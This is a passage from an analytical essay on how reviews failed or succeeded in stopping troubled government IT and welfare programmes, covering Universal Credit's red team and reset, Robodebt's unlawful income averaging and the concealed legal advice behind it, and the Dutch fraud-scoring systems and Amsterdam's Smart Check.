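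Although the reviewers were outside the project team, they may have had a stake in its plan. Computer Weekly's *Universal Credit failures put coalition ICT strategy in purdah* argues that the Cabinet Office, where the MPA sat, was loading the project with its own reforms, including agile development and a new way of checking people's identity online. The article is polemical, but the reviewers did encourage the department to consider a system that other benefits could reuse, because the government wanted more reuse.

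### Reviews with little effect

The National Audit Office lists a dozen major reviews of Universal Credit between March 2011 and August 2013, seven of them before 2013. They repeatedly found that the department had no detailed design showing how the finished system would work. Without one, it could not decide how to keep claimants' transactions secure. The Major Projects Authority rated its recommendations on security "high" in November 2011, "critical" in May 2012 and "urgent" in February 2013.

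Lord Freud, the minister for welfare reform, told the House of Lords in December 2011 that the department was taking the MPA's recommendations forward (Parallel Parliament, 2011). The department's internal auditors found that it did implement most recommendations between November 2011 and April 2012. By January 2013, however, it had failed to fully implement 67% of the recommendations made in 2012. According to the National Audit Office, the department couldn't carry them out while it was still unsure how Universal Credit would work. A department can therefore have a high completion rate for months while its most important problem remains unsolved.

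The MPA's reviews were advisory. In a debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2018), a minister later described them as perspectives to be considered by the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the project. The reviews also depended heavily on what the department chose to tell the reviewers. Reviews in mid-2012 found a "fortress" mentality in the project team and a culture of "good news" reporting, which discouraged people from discussing risks openly.

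Many people outside the project's leadership knew about the trouble. *Excellent reports on lessons from Universal Credit IT project published today* (Collins, 2016) quotes a history by Timmins that describes an official's visit in June 2011 to Warrington, where much of the IT team worked. After the official gave a talk, several freelancers stayed behind to say that the project was a train crash on the way. Their message reached the Cabinet Office but apparently not the department's own minister, Iain Duncan Smith.

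The main suppliers, Accenture, HP and IBM, also sent formal warning letters. One supplier summed up the message as "We'll go on taking your money. But it isn't going to work." Stephen Brien, Duncan Smith's adviser, doubted that the minister saw these letters at the time. Brien admitted that the department had treated the MPA's reviews as a siege, in which everyone had to defend the project instead of asking whether it was on course.

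### The minister's red team

Duncan Smith eventually got his own red team, though accounts seem to disagree about whether it dates from 2011 or 2012. Brien said the department decided on one between the end of 2011 and the spring of 2012. Duncan Smith said in a Commons debate, republished by Parallel Parliament (2013), that he had started an independent review in early 2012. He dated a different precaution to 2011, the addition of a small pilot called the "pathfinder".

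The National Audit Office lists two red-team reviews, one of online fraud in June 2012 and a broader one in July. In Timmins's earlier history, the minister's report arrives at the end of July. The red team therefore did its work in 2012, even if officials had begun discussing the idea a few weeks before the year began.

This review alerted the minister to the danger. Duncan Smith told Timmins that the MPA's process "failed me" by not warning early enough, and that the red team had done so. The complaint has some basis, because people who had seen the MPA's November 2011 report said it did not state the danger plainly. In October 2012 the department replaced the programme director and the director of IT, but it did not announce any change to the national launch date.

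The red team was also less independent than Duncan Smith's description suggests. The National Audit Office calls the July review "supplier-led", so companies building the system had a leading part in judging the project. They knew the project well, but they also had an interest in blaming the department.

### Two weeks in January 2013

The MPA normally reviewed documents and interviewed a project's senior staff, but in January 2013 its reviewers spent two weeks on Universal Credit and went to Warrington. Tom Loosemore, who led the visit, told Timmins that they interviewed people one at a time and promised not to attribute anything they said. Some burst into tears with relief at being able to tell someone what was happening. A young man who worked for a supplier begged the reviewers not to put the system online because its security was a disaster.

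The official findings were as bleak as these recollections. The MPA's review rated its confidence in the project "Red", according to *Universal Credit How did it go so wrong*. It found potentially serious security risks and a pilot system that relied on staff to handle changes in a claimant's circumstances by hand. That would make the pilot very hard to expand, since people on benefits often change jobs, homes or relationships.

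The findings went to the Major Projects Review Group, a panel of senior people from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, which recommended an immediate pause. In February, ministers and officials from both departments met their counterparts from Work and Pensions, and the government stopped development funding. David Pitchford, the head of the MPA, had called for a "radical assault" on the project and said ministers should consider closing it if that did not work, according to Timmins (2016). Pitchford then took charge for a 13-week "reset", which produced a design and 99 detailed recommendations.

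Danny Alexander, the Treasury minister in charge of spending, continued some of the funding, and the pilot opened in April at one site instead of four. It accepted only the simplest cases, such as unemployed single people without children. The department still had not finished its operational testing when the system went live.

Parliament heard little of this. On 5 March, about a month after the reset began, Duncan Smith told the Commons that the work was going exactly to plan. In May the government published a rating for the project. Timmins reports it as red, but a news report from the time, preserved by News Sniffer, gives the milder "amber-red". MPs learned of the reset in September, when the National Audit Office published its report. Five of the MPA's reviews from 2012 to 2015 were still secret in December 2017, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit Project Assessment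 Reviews Debate* (2017).

### Why the last review worked

The table puts the five questions from the first section to both projects.

| Question | HealthCare.gov, 2011–13 | Universal Credit, 2011–12 | Universal Credit, January 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered the reviews? | Decisions by the agency and the health secretary | The prime minister's mandate; for the red team, the minister's concern | The prime minister's mandate |
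| How independent were they? | Outside advisers working for the agency or department | A central government body; for the red team, suppliers | A central government body |
| What could they examine? | Documents, code and management | Mainly documents and senior staff's accounts | The same, plus the Warrington site and junior staff |
| Who received the findings? | Technical staff or senior officials, rarely both | The department and, at times, a central panel | The department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office |
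| Who had stopping power? | The agency's leaders, who did not use it | The Treasury and Cabinet Office, which blocked one part | The Treasury and Cabinet Office, which cut off the money |

The two projects differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to prove much. A better comparison is between the MPA's earlier reviews of Universal Credit and its last one before the reset, because the same organisation reviewed the same project each time.

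The Treasury and the Cabinet Office already had control over spending. In October 2012 the Cabinet Office had rejected the department's £55 million plan for hardware and networks and approved a £2 million stopgap for the pilot. The Major Projects Review Group had also considered Universal Credit in May 2012 without pausing it. Besides control over spending, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office needed convincing evidence that the project was failing, which the confidential interviews helped to provide.

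There are other possible explanations. The launch was closer by January 2013, and the problems had had longer to grow. The department attributed the reset to Philip Langsdale's death in December 2012. He had taken over the project that autumn and begun to change it. Both the timing and his death probably contributed. But the freelancers at Warrington had been willing to talk in June 2011, so a confidential visit might have revealed the trouble a year and a half earlier.

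Junior staff were worried about HealthCare.gov too. A member of CMS's technical staff wrote in an email, "We are in bad shape. Perhaps worse than ever". The health department's IT leaders asked CMS for more information that summer and did not get it. On Universal Credit, the MPA had learned not to rely on what the project's leaders told it, so it examined the project directly.

The launch dates also mattered, and both were political. Brien says that Universal Credit had to start before the 2015 election so that a new government could not easily abandon it. But the Treasury had been hostile to Universal Credit from the beginning, so it had little reason to protect Duncan Smith's timetable. The White House had publicly promised the date for HealthCare.gov, so a CMS official who wanted a delay had no obvious ally higher up. Universal Credit's ministers could also keep a tiny pilot going while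 they stopped the rest, whereas HealthCare.gov opened in 36 states at once.

### The cost of stopping late

HealthCare.gov was working reasonably well two months after its failed launch, while Universal Credit needed more than a decade after its reset. But launching on time and repairing the system afterwards was much less dangerous for HealthCare.gov than it would have been for Universal Credit. People who could not use HealthCare.gov could still apply on paper or by telephone, and nobody's cover was due to start for another three months. Timmins points out in an earlier history that a failed Universal Credit payment can take away almost all of a person's state support at once, because one payment has replaced six. Officials should not find the faults in such a system by launching it to everyone.

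The department would still have done better to stop sooner. It had spent £303 million on IT by April 2013, and that May it identified £34 million of software to write off. By late 2014 it had written off or written down about £130 million. The department's December 2012 plan shows £106 million of investment in the two years to April 2012 and £318 million in the following year, so a halt in May 2012, when the MPA rated the lack of a design "critical", would have come before most of the money was spent.

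Even after the reset, ministers found it hard to abandon the software they had bought. At a meeting in November 2013, the Cabinet Office minister, Francis Maude, wanted to scrap it and keep only a new version that a small team was building, but ministers decided to run both. Freud believed that scrapping the old system would have ended Universal Credit itself. In the UK Parliament's *Universal Credit report*, the Public Accounts Committee accepted that the department might get some use from the existing IT but warned it not to throw good money after bad.

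The delay probably cost more than the discarded software. The department had estimated that moving people to Universal Credit three months late would reduce its savings by £240 million up to April 2015. In March 2026 Timmins expected the last claimants to transfer later that year, almost nine years behind schedule.

Some of that delay had other causes. The first timetable was never realistic. In 2007 Freud had estimated that a new benefit system would take at least eight years to introduce. Ministers also changed the rules after 2015, and developers had to rewrite much of the software. The estimated cost of introducing Universal Credit rose less sharply, from £2.4 billion in 2013 to £2.9 billion in the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024), an increase of about a fifth before adjusting for inflation.

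### An independent chair

Howard Shiplee, who took over the project in May 2013, brought in Sir Robert Walmsley, a former head of defence procurement, as independent chair of the programme board, the project's main oversight meeting. Until then the senior responsible owner had chaired the board, and so led the scrutiny of his own plans. The board had also been so disorganised in 2012 that 50 different people attended as core members. One of the department's directors told Timmins that people could now talk about what was going badly without feeling they were insulting the person in charge.

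Neil Couling, who succeeded Shiplee in 2014 and led the project for the next decade, also praised the quality of challenge on the board. These are insiders' views, and the new chair was only one of several improvements. The project also had a stable leader and expanded much more cautiously. The new digital system began in November 2014 with 24 claimants, while more than 100 people watched for problems. Nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to Walmsley, but an independent chair costs very little and removes an obvious reason for staff to keep quiet.

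It did not make the department equally receptive to bad news from outside. Universal Credit initially made people wait six weeks for their first payment, and in 2017 Citizens Advice, a charity, reported that waits of ten or twelve weeks were not unusual. Rent arrears rose and some people lost their homes. The starting gate reviewers had asked whether the department could deliver Universal Credit, but had paid little attention to how a long wait would affect families with no savings. In 2018 the National Audit Office found that the department often dismissed evidence of hardship because claimants could ask for an advance, which they had to repay.

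## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that claimed money back from current and former welfare recipients. Officials had to ask whether the law allowed it as well as whether it would work, which was the main question for reviewers of HealthCare.gov and Universal Credit. Almost two years before the national rollout in September 2016, government lawyers questioned in writing whether the scheme's method was legal, but the government kept using it until November 2019.

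The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), discusses two departments. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and devised Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and had the expertise in welfare law.

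### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office only a total for each worker, for a period of up to a full financial year. Robodebt divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

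Suppose someone earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and draws benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, truthfully reporting no earnings. The employer has told the tax office only that it paid A$16,900 that year, so averaging gives an income of A$650 for each of the 26 fortnights. If, for illustration, benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, the system calculates an overpayment of A$250 a fortnight, half of the A$500 above the threshold. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of A$3,250, although the person owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, in this case A$325.

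Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. It would also have been accurate in this example if the employer had given exact dates, because the income would then have been averaged over only the 13 fortnights of work. It is inaccurate for people whose work starts and stops, many of whom claim benefits for that reason.

Before Robodebt, officials rarely averaged income, and usually did so when the recipient agreed that the result was fair. Each year they manually checked about 20,000 of the files most likely to contain an overpayment, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the department sent recipients a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. Some people needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told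 them to keep payslips for only six months.

Robodebt's appeal was the number of cases the department could process. Human Services planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the old rate. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. The Royal Commission thought the reasoning behind the expected savings was poor. A mismatch between two sets of records does not prove an overpayment, and officers had probably already recovered most of the money when they checked the worst cases by hand.

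### Legal advice in 2014

The compliance branch of Human Services proposed the method in June 2014, claiming in a paper that "legislation itself is not a barrier". According to an official summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the branch had completely misunderstood the provision it cited, which allowed averaging only in specific circumstances. The officials behind the paper were not lawyers, and the commission found no evidence that they knew at this stage that the plan was unlawful.

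Social Services objected almost at once. Officials from the two departments discussed the idea in October 2014 at informal meetings without agendas or minutes. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, wrote in November that the department would not support the proposal because the law required a fortnightly assessment. The department's lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging over a year "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

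*Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the legal magazine *LSJ*, reports that the commission found no evidence that Social Services passed the legal advice on to Human Services that year, so Human Services apparently did not see it. Even if it had, an enthusiastic reader could have taken the lawyers' cautious "may not" as permission to carry on.

In 2014 Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts its staff had worked out by hand, and the figures differed in just over 95% of cases. A difference could be a few dollars or a few thousand, so the debts were not necessarily badly wrong, but averaging hardly ever gave the right figure. A red team attacking the finished system would have been unlikely to produce a more damaging result than this simple, cheap test.

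Nobody stopped work on the proposal. Ministers wanted savings from welfare, and the compliance branch was under pressure to review more cases. The Mandarin reports that Jason Ryman, one of the officials developing the plan, shared a colleague's reservations about it but felt there was no time to resolve them. Some people in Human Services were also reluctant to share information with Social Services, the department most likely to object.

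### Ministers and Cabinet in 2015

The objections became more direct in January 2015, when a Social Services official named Whitecross emailed Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in the department, strongly advising against the proposal. Wilson later agreed in evidence that the legal advice was "unequivocal". She probably raised the department's concerns with its head, Finn Pratt. On 16 January, Human Services sent its minister, Marise Payne, a briefing that mentioned a possible need to change the law, according to LSJ.

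Four days later Social Services sent Human Services a list of its concerns. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for business integrity at Human Services, passed it to two subordinates with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Ryman drafted a reply, and Britton, one of the two subordinates, sent it back to Withnell. All three later accepted that it did not address the legal problem. After receiving the reply, Withnell removed every mention of averaging and of new legislation from the draft briefing for Scott Morrison, the minister for social services.

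After further comments from Social Services, the final version did state that the law would have to change, but it did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary legislation.

Such a law would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition from Parliament and the public. By 3 March, eleven days after Morrison's signature, Human Services had prepared a budget proposal that said no legislation was needed. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

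The Expenditure Review Committee of Cabinet, which decides on spending proposals, approved the proposal on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, records that it was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. Ministers with that many proposals to consider were unlikely to look for a problem that the paper concealed.

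The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell; Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services; and Malisa Golightly, one of its deputy secretaries, all knew in February that the plan depended on averaging. Morrison had at least read that the law needed to change. Cabinet ministers who had not followed the proposal's development were likely to be misled. The commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had changed so much in those few days, because it still covered the same 866,857 reviews and promised almost the same savings.

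The committee could refuse to fund the scheme, but it depended on a description written by the people who wanted the money.

### The pilots and the limited release

Human Services tested the approach in 2015 by having staff do by hand what the online system would later do automatically. Only about 40% of the people it wrote to responded. Some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. The low response rate mattered because the system would average the income of anyone who did not answer.

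By then officials could have estimated the error rate from two of their own figures. If 60% of people did not reply, and averaging gave the wrong amount 95% of the time, about 57% of all reviews (0.6 × 0.95) could end in a wrong amount. This estimate is rough, because the people who did not reply may have differed from those in the 2014 comparison. But even half that rate would have meant hundreds of thousands of errors in the planned reviews.

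The online system began with a limited release in July 2016. The last part of this trial involved around 1,000 recipients, and in September the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. It had not properly evaluated the earlier pilot or the manual programme, and had not tested the online screens on users, which it planned to do in 2017. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. When it failed to match an employer's name, it could count the same earnings twice.

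Staff had taken advice on "behavioural insights" (findings about how people respond to official messages), and deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to go online. No one had asked welfare organisations how recipients might cope. By 27 January 2017, Human Services had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online programme. Some of them had replied, but had only confirmed their annual income without being told how the system would use it.

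The five questions from the first section show how differently the three early checks worked.

| Question | Legal advice, 2014–15 | Cabinet committee, March 2015 | Pilots and limited release, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered it? | Social Services' doubts about the proposal | The annual budget | Human Services' own plans |
| How independent was it? | A separate department | Ministers, who relied on Human Services' paper | Human Services tested its own scheme |
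| What could it examine? | The proposed method | A paper that left out averaging | The letters, the replies and later the working system |
| Who received the findings? | Senior officials and, in part, two ministers | Ministers | Human Services |
| Who had stopping power? | Ministers; the lawyers could only advise | The committee | Human Services and ministers |

The committee had the clearest power to stop the scheme but knew the least about it. Human Services had the best information, but it had promised the savings.

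### Three more years of warnings

The public discovered the flaw within about three months. In December 2016 newspapers and social media carried many stories of false debts, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. There were also reports that a young man had killed himself. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to tell the minister for human services that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. It also complained about the penalty, the online system and the difficulty of finding old records.

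In the Royal Commission's view, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt in early 2017. Human Services paused the online system that January to improve it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, but continued to use averaging. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, guidance for staff at the agency that replaced Human Services, lists two later versions under new names. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 online reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two later versions, so about four-fifths of these reviews came after the flaw was public.

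The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services had just obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers that Human Services could use averaging "as a last resort". The advice cited no statute or case. Social Services gave it to the Ombudsman but at first withheld the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 advice and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet their concerns.

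In April the Ombudsman reported many technical problems but accepted that the system calculated accurate debts from the information available. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. A weak review can therefore be worse than none, because the people running a bad system can cite it as independent support.

Human Services also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in 2017 to help with Robodebt's operating problems. PwC prepared a critical report, but the government never took delivery of it. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that officials could not use averaged tax data to decide what benefit a person was entitled to. Nobody acted on the advice or asked the firm to finalise it.

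The Royal Commission recommended that officials either finalise draft legal advice within three months or write down why they had not. This would make it harder to leave unwelcome advice in draft, but it applies only to legal advice. A department could still let a consultant's unfavourable report lapse, unless the contract required a final version and specified who else should receive a copy.

Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge government decisions without going to court, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected the debts in those cases but otherwise continued as before. It did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, which might have settled the question for everybody. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients had no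 easy way to find out that somebody had already won the same argument.

Two Federal Court cases led to the end of the scheme. In the first, brought by a woman named Masterton, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish her debt. Human Services recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. That November, five years after the first legal advice on averaging, the government settled the second case, Amato, and stopped raising debts solely by averaging.

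### Where the two inquiries disagree

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. The NACC interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses and published its findings in March 2026. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not.

The two inquiries largely agree about Wilson. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson intentionally misled, or tried to mislead, the Ombudsman by leaving out the 2014 advice and then giving the false account of a revised scheme.

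The Royal Commission and the anti-corruption body both found that Withnell had deliberately deceived others, but they identified different victims. The Commission believed that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet. The anti-corruption body found that Withnell had misled Social Services officials while the departments were preparing the Cabinet submission. The second finding helps explain why the strongest critics of averaging did not block the final paper. Consulting another department is a much weaker safeguard if the project team can give it a false description of the proposal.

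The Royal Commission and the later investigation disagreed most clearly about Catherine Halbert, another senior official at Social Services. The Commission found that Halbert had knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect. The later investigation cleared her of corrupt conduct, along with Morrison, Campbell and Annette Musolino, the former chief lawyer at Human Services.

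These decisions do not mean that the four acted well. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) examined whether each person's conduct in particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 was corrupt under its own statute, whereas the Royal Commission investigated the whole scheme. An official can know about a serious flaw and fail to act without meeting a legal definition of corruption. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because important admissions they made during its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

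### What a pre-mortem could have added

Before Cabinet approved Robodebt, officials already knew its two worst problems, that averaging gave inaccurate results and that government lawyers thought it conflicted with the law, so a pre-mortem would not have discovered either. In the calculation from the first section, the chance of finding the flaw was close to 100%, but the chance of Cabinet hearing about it was near zero.

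A pre-mortem might still have found other problems. The planners gave little thought to the people who would receive the letters. Someone from a welfare charity could have told them that recipients move house, throw away payslips and avoid former employers who treated them badly. The Australian Council of Social Service raised much of this in its letter of December 2016, a few months after the national rollout, and could probably have raised it beforehand. A pre-mortem held only within the compliance branch would have been less likely to identify these problems.

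The results of a pre-mortem would also have depended on how the team defined failure. If the team had imagined missing its savings target, it might have questioned how many people really owed money, a useful question because the savings never reached the forecast. Imagining a court ordering the government to repay every debt would have led the team directly to the legal advice.

A joint session with Social Services could also have combined the two departments' knowledge. An objection is harder to hide once somebody has read it aloud and a colleague has written it down. But Human Services would have had to invite its critics, and Withnell was telling subordinates not to forward their comments. A voluntary exercise is much better at helping reluctant people speak up than at stopping a manager who wants to keep a problem quiet.

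On 24 December 2014, the day after Morrison became minister for social services, the government commissioned Peter Shergold, a former head of the public service, to review how it ran large programmes. *Learning from Failure* (Shergold, 2015) drew on an earlier royal commission into a failed home insulation programme, which had traced many of the programme's mistakes to overconfidence. Shergold finished the review in August 2015, too late to inform the Cabinet decision on Robodebt but more than a year before the national rollout.

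Shergold wanted public servants to give ministers significant advice in writing and departments to appoint senior risk officers. He also wanted every major Cabinet proposal to come with a risk management plan that other ministers could read. The review criticised the public service for relying too much on finding problems after the event and "not enough looking forward to prevent mistakes occurring". It presented these ideas as conclusions for discussion, so the government had no formal recommendations to accept or reject.

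Written advice alone would not have stopped Robodebt, because the Department of Social Services had already put its objections in writing. A risk plan would have given ministers a second chance to notice the problem, but the officials who removed the mention of averaging from the Cabinet paper could have left it out of the plan too. Shergold's approach depends on officials being honest with ministers, which more paperwork does not ensure.

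Shergold also argued that officials would write more frankly if their advice stayed confidential. The Royal Commission took nearly the opposite view about Cabinet papers and proposed repealing the rule that automatically exempts them from freedom of information requests. The government refused, citing the need for frank discussion. In the Robodebt case, the lawyers at Social Services gave reasonably frank advice, but keeping it confidential mainly helped the people who ignored it.

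A more promising remedy is to let someone other than the project team decide what Cabinet sees. The Royal Commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needed a change in the law, and that officials attach any legal advice about this. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) reports that the government counted both recommendations as implemented by November 2024. But the government had accepted the second only in principle, because it thought ministers would find short summaries more helpful than complete legal opinions.

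Robodebt passed through Cabinet because of what officials left out of a summary, though busy ministers would probably still prefer one. Another new requirement reduces this danger: officials must now state in a proposal whether the Australian Government Solicitor, a central government legal service, has reviewed and agreed with the advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered the reforms to budgeting and to dealings with the Ombudsman sufficient to prevent the same kind of corruption. The reforms should at least force a dishonest official to make a specific false statement, whereas omitting a word was enough in 2015.

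### A scheme that nobody bought

Purchasing rules would have done very little to prevent Robodebt. Human Services officials devised the scheme themselves, and its central flaw was a rule that divided income by the number of fortnights. There was no vendor for the government to question about training data or error rates in a tender. Mulligan and Bamberger worried that governments let companies make policy through software, but here public servants made the policy and then automated it.

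The department hired PwC, brought in temporary workers when the online system failed and used private debt collectors. Purchasing officials could have checked whether each contract offered value for money without asking whether the debts were real. A rule that required worst-case analysis only when a department signs a contract for an automated system would also have missed Robodebt, because these contracts were for services around the scheme.

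Such a rule would also give departments an incentive to avoid the analysis by building risky systems themselves. It makes more sense to require the analysis whenever a system will make or strongly influence decisions about people, whoever builds it.

### Refunds and settlements

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false or legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them. Altogether it had to repay or cancel A$1.751 billion of debts, slightly more than the A$1.7 billion that the original budget package was supposed to save.

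A first class action settled for A$112 million. Victims later obtained a second settlement using evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, as SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports. It is worth A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The two settlements, refunds and cancelled debts total just over A$2.4 billion.

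The claimants should receive their compensation before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed a law in September to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without it, compensation for false welfare debts could have reduced some people's welfare payments.

These figures leave out the time people spent disputing debts and the distress the scheme caused, including the suicides linked to it. They also leave out what the government spent running and investigating Robodebt. Cabinet could have avoided nearly all of this by reading the advice from Social Services in March 2015.

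### Rules for the next automated system

Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. In Recommendation 17.1, the Commission said the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the algorithms and business rules. In Recommendation 17.2, it said the government should consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated systems, including for fairness and ease of use.

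Publishing the business rules might well have exposed Robodebt before its launch. Even without the code, the error would have been obvious to anyone who read that the system divided annual income evenly across fortnights and knew that benefits depended on the income earned in each fortnight. But neither recommendation expressly requires a department to analyse a system before using it, and the proposed body could audit a system but not necessarily stop it.

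The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023 and promised a legal framework. A year later it still listed both as "ongoing". In September 2026 the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting on the framework, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). The same page reports that at least 23 federal agencies use automated decision-making and that only four say so explicitly on their websites.

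Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, had lost patience with the delay and introduced a private member's bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to disclose their use of automation, let humans override high-risk decisions and give people a right to a quick review. The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

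Chaney's main example is a tool that sets older people's funding for care at home. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that for most of a year, staff could not override the tool's decisions even when they believed them wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed changes to decisions that were "clearly incorrect". Critics expect similar trouble in disability support. In June, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) published a warning that a bill on the national disability insurance scheme would permit automated decisions with very few safeguards.

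The right to a human review would help people who receive a wrong decision and have the energy to challenge it. Carney, a law professor whose earlier criticism of averaging helped prompt the Clayton Utz advice, thinks Australia has now restored adequate ways to correct individual errors. But he argues that the reforms do much less to prevent harm to whole groups. Robodebt's history supports his argument, since tribunal members cancelled individual debts for years while Human Services sent thousands more. He adds that tribunals, courts and preventive rules have also failed in welfare cases abroad, most famously in the Dutch scandals.

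Australia has a newer requirement that applies before a system is in use. The Digital Transformation Agency's policy on AI in government, revised in December 2025, is phasing in impact assessments for certain uses of AI. But Robodebt was not AI in the usual sense. Carney cites a Senate committee's definition of AI as a system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions "without explicit programming", whereas officials programmed Robodebt to follow a fixed rule. A department planning the same scheme today could reasonably conclude that the policy did not apply to it.

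## Dutch welfare fraud systems and the Amsterdam pilot

Robodebt applied one fixed rule to everybody. The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, instead used a model trained on past cases to score each parent's application for the risk that the claim was wrong. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications. One input to the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the country's data protection authority ruled that using this input was discriminatory.

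A high score led only to a check, but a check could ruin a family because officials often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published by MIT Technology Review, the scheme wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations pushed families into debt and some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. No Dutch rule had required a human rights assessment before the tax authority used the model. Its inputs included citizenship, which anyone who read the list could have questioned.

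### The court ruling against SyRI

In February 2020 the district court in The Hague stopped another anti-fraud system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), ruling that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI combined personal data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud.

According to Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, the court found that the law failed to strike a fair balance between the public interest it served and people's privacy. The law did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as a higher fraud risk, and it gave no information about the algorithm or its risk indicators. Nobody told people that SyRI had processed their data, so they could not defend themselves.

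The ruling ended SyRI, whereas few of the reviews of HealthCare.gov, Universal Credit or Robodebt ended the programs they examined. But it came more than five years after the law took effect, and only because campaigners sued. The court judged the legislation without establishing whether SyRI discriminated or how much fraud it found. A government could meet many of the court's objections by being more open about its next model, as Amsterdam was already planning to be.

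### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Caseworkers had made that choice until then. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, yet more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city was less interested in catching fraudsters than in keeping vulnerable people out of debt, because recipients must repay any overpayment. In one document, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

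The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that scores each characteristic separately and then adds up the scores. Officials can therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, contributed to the total. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that how the model arrives at each score is still obscure. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and eventually age, along with postal codes, which can reveal a person's ethnic background.

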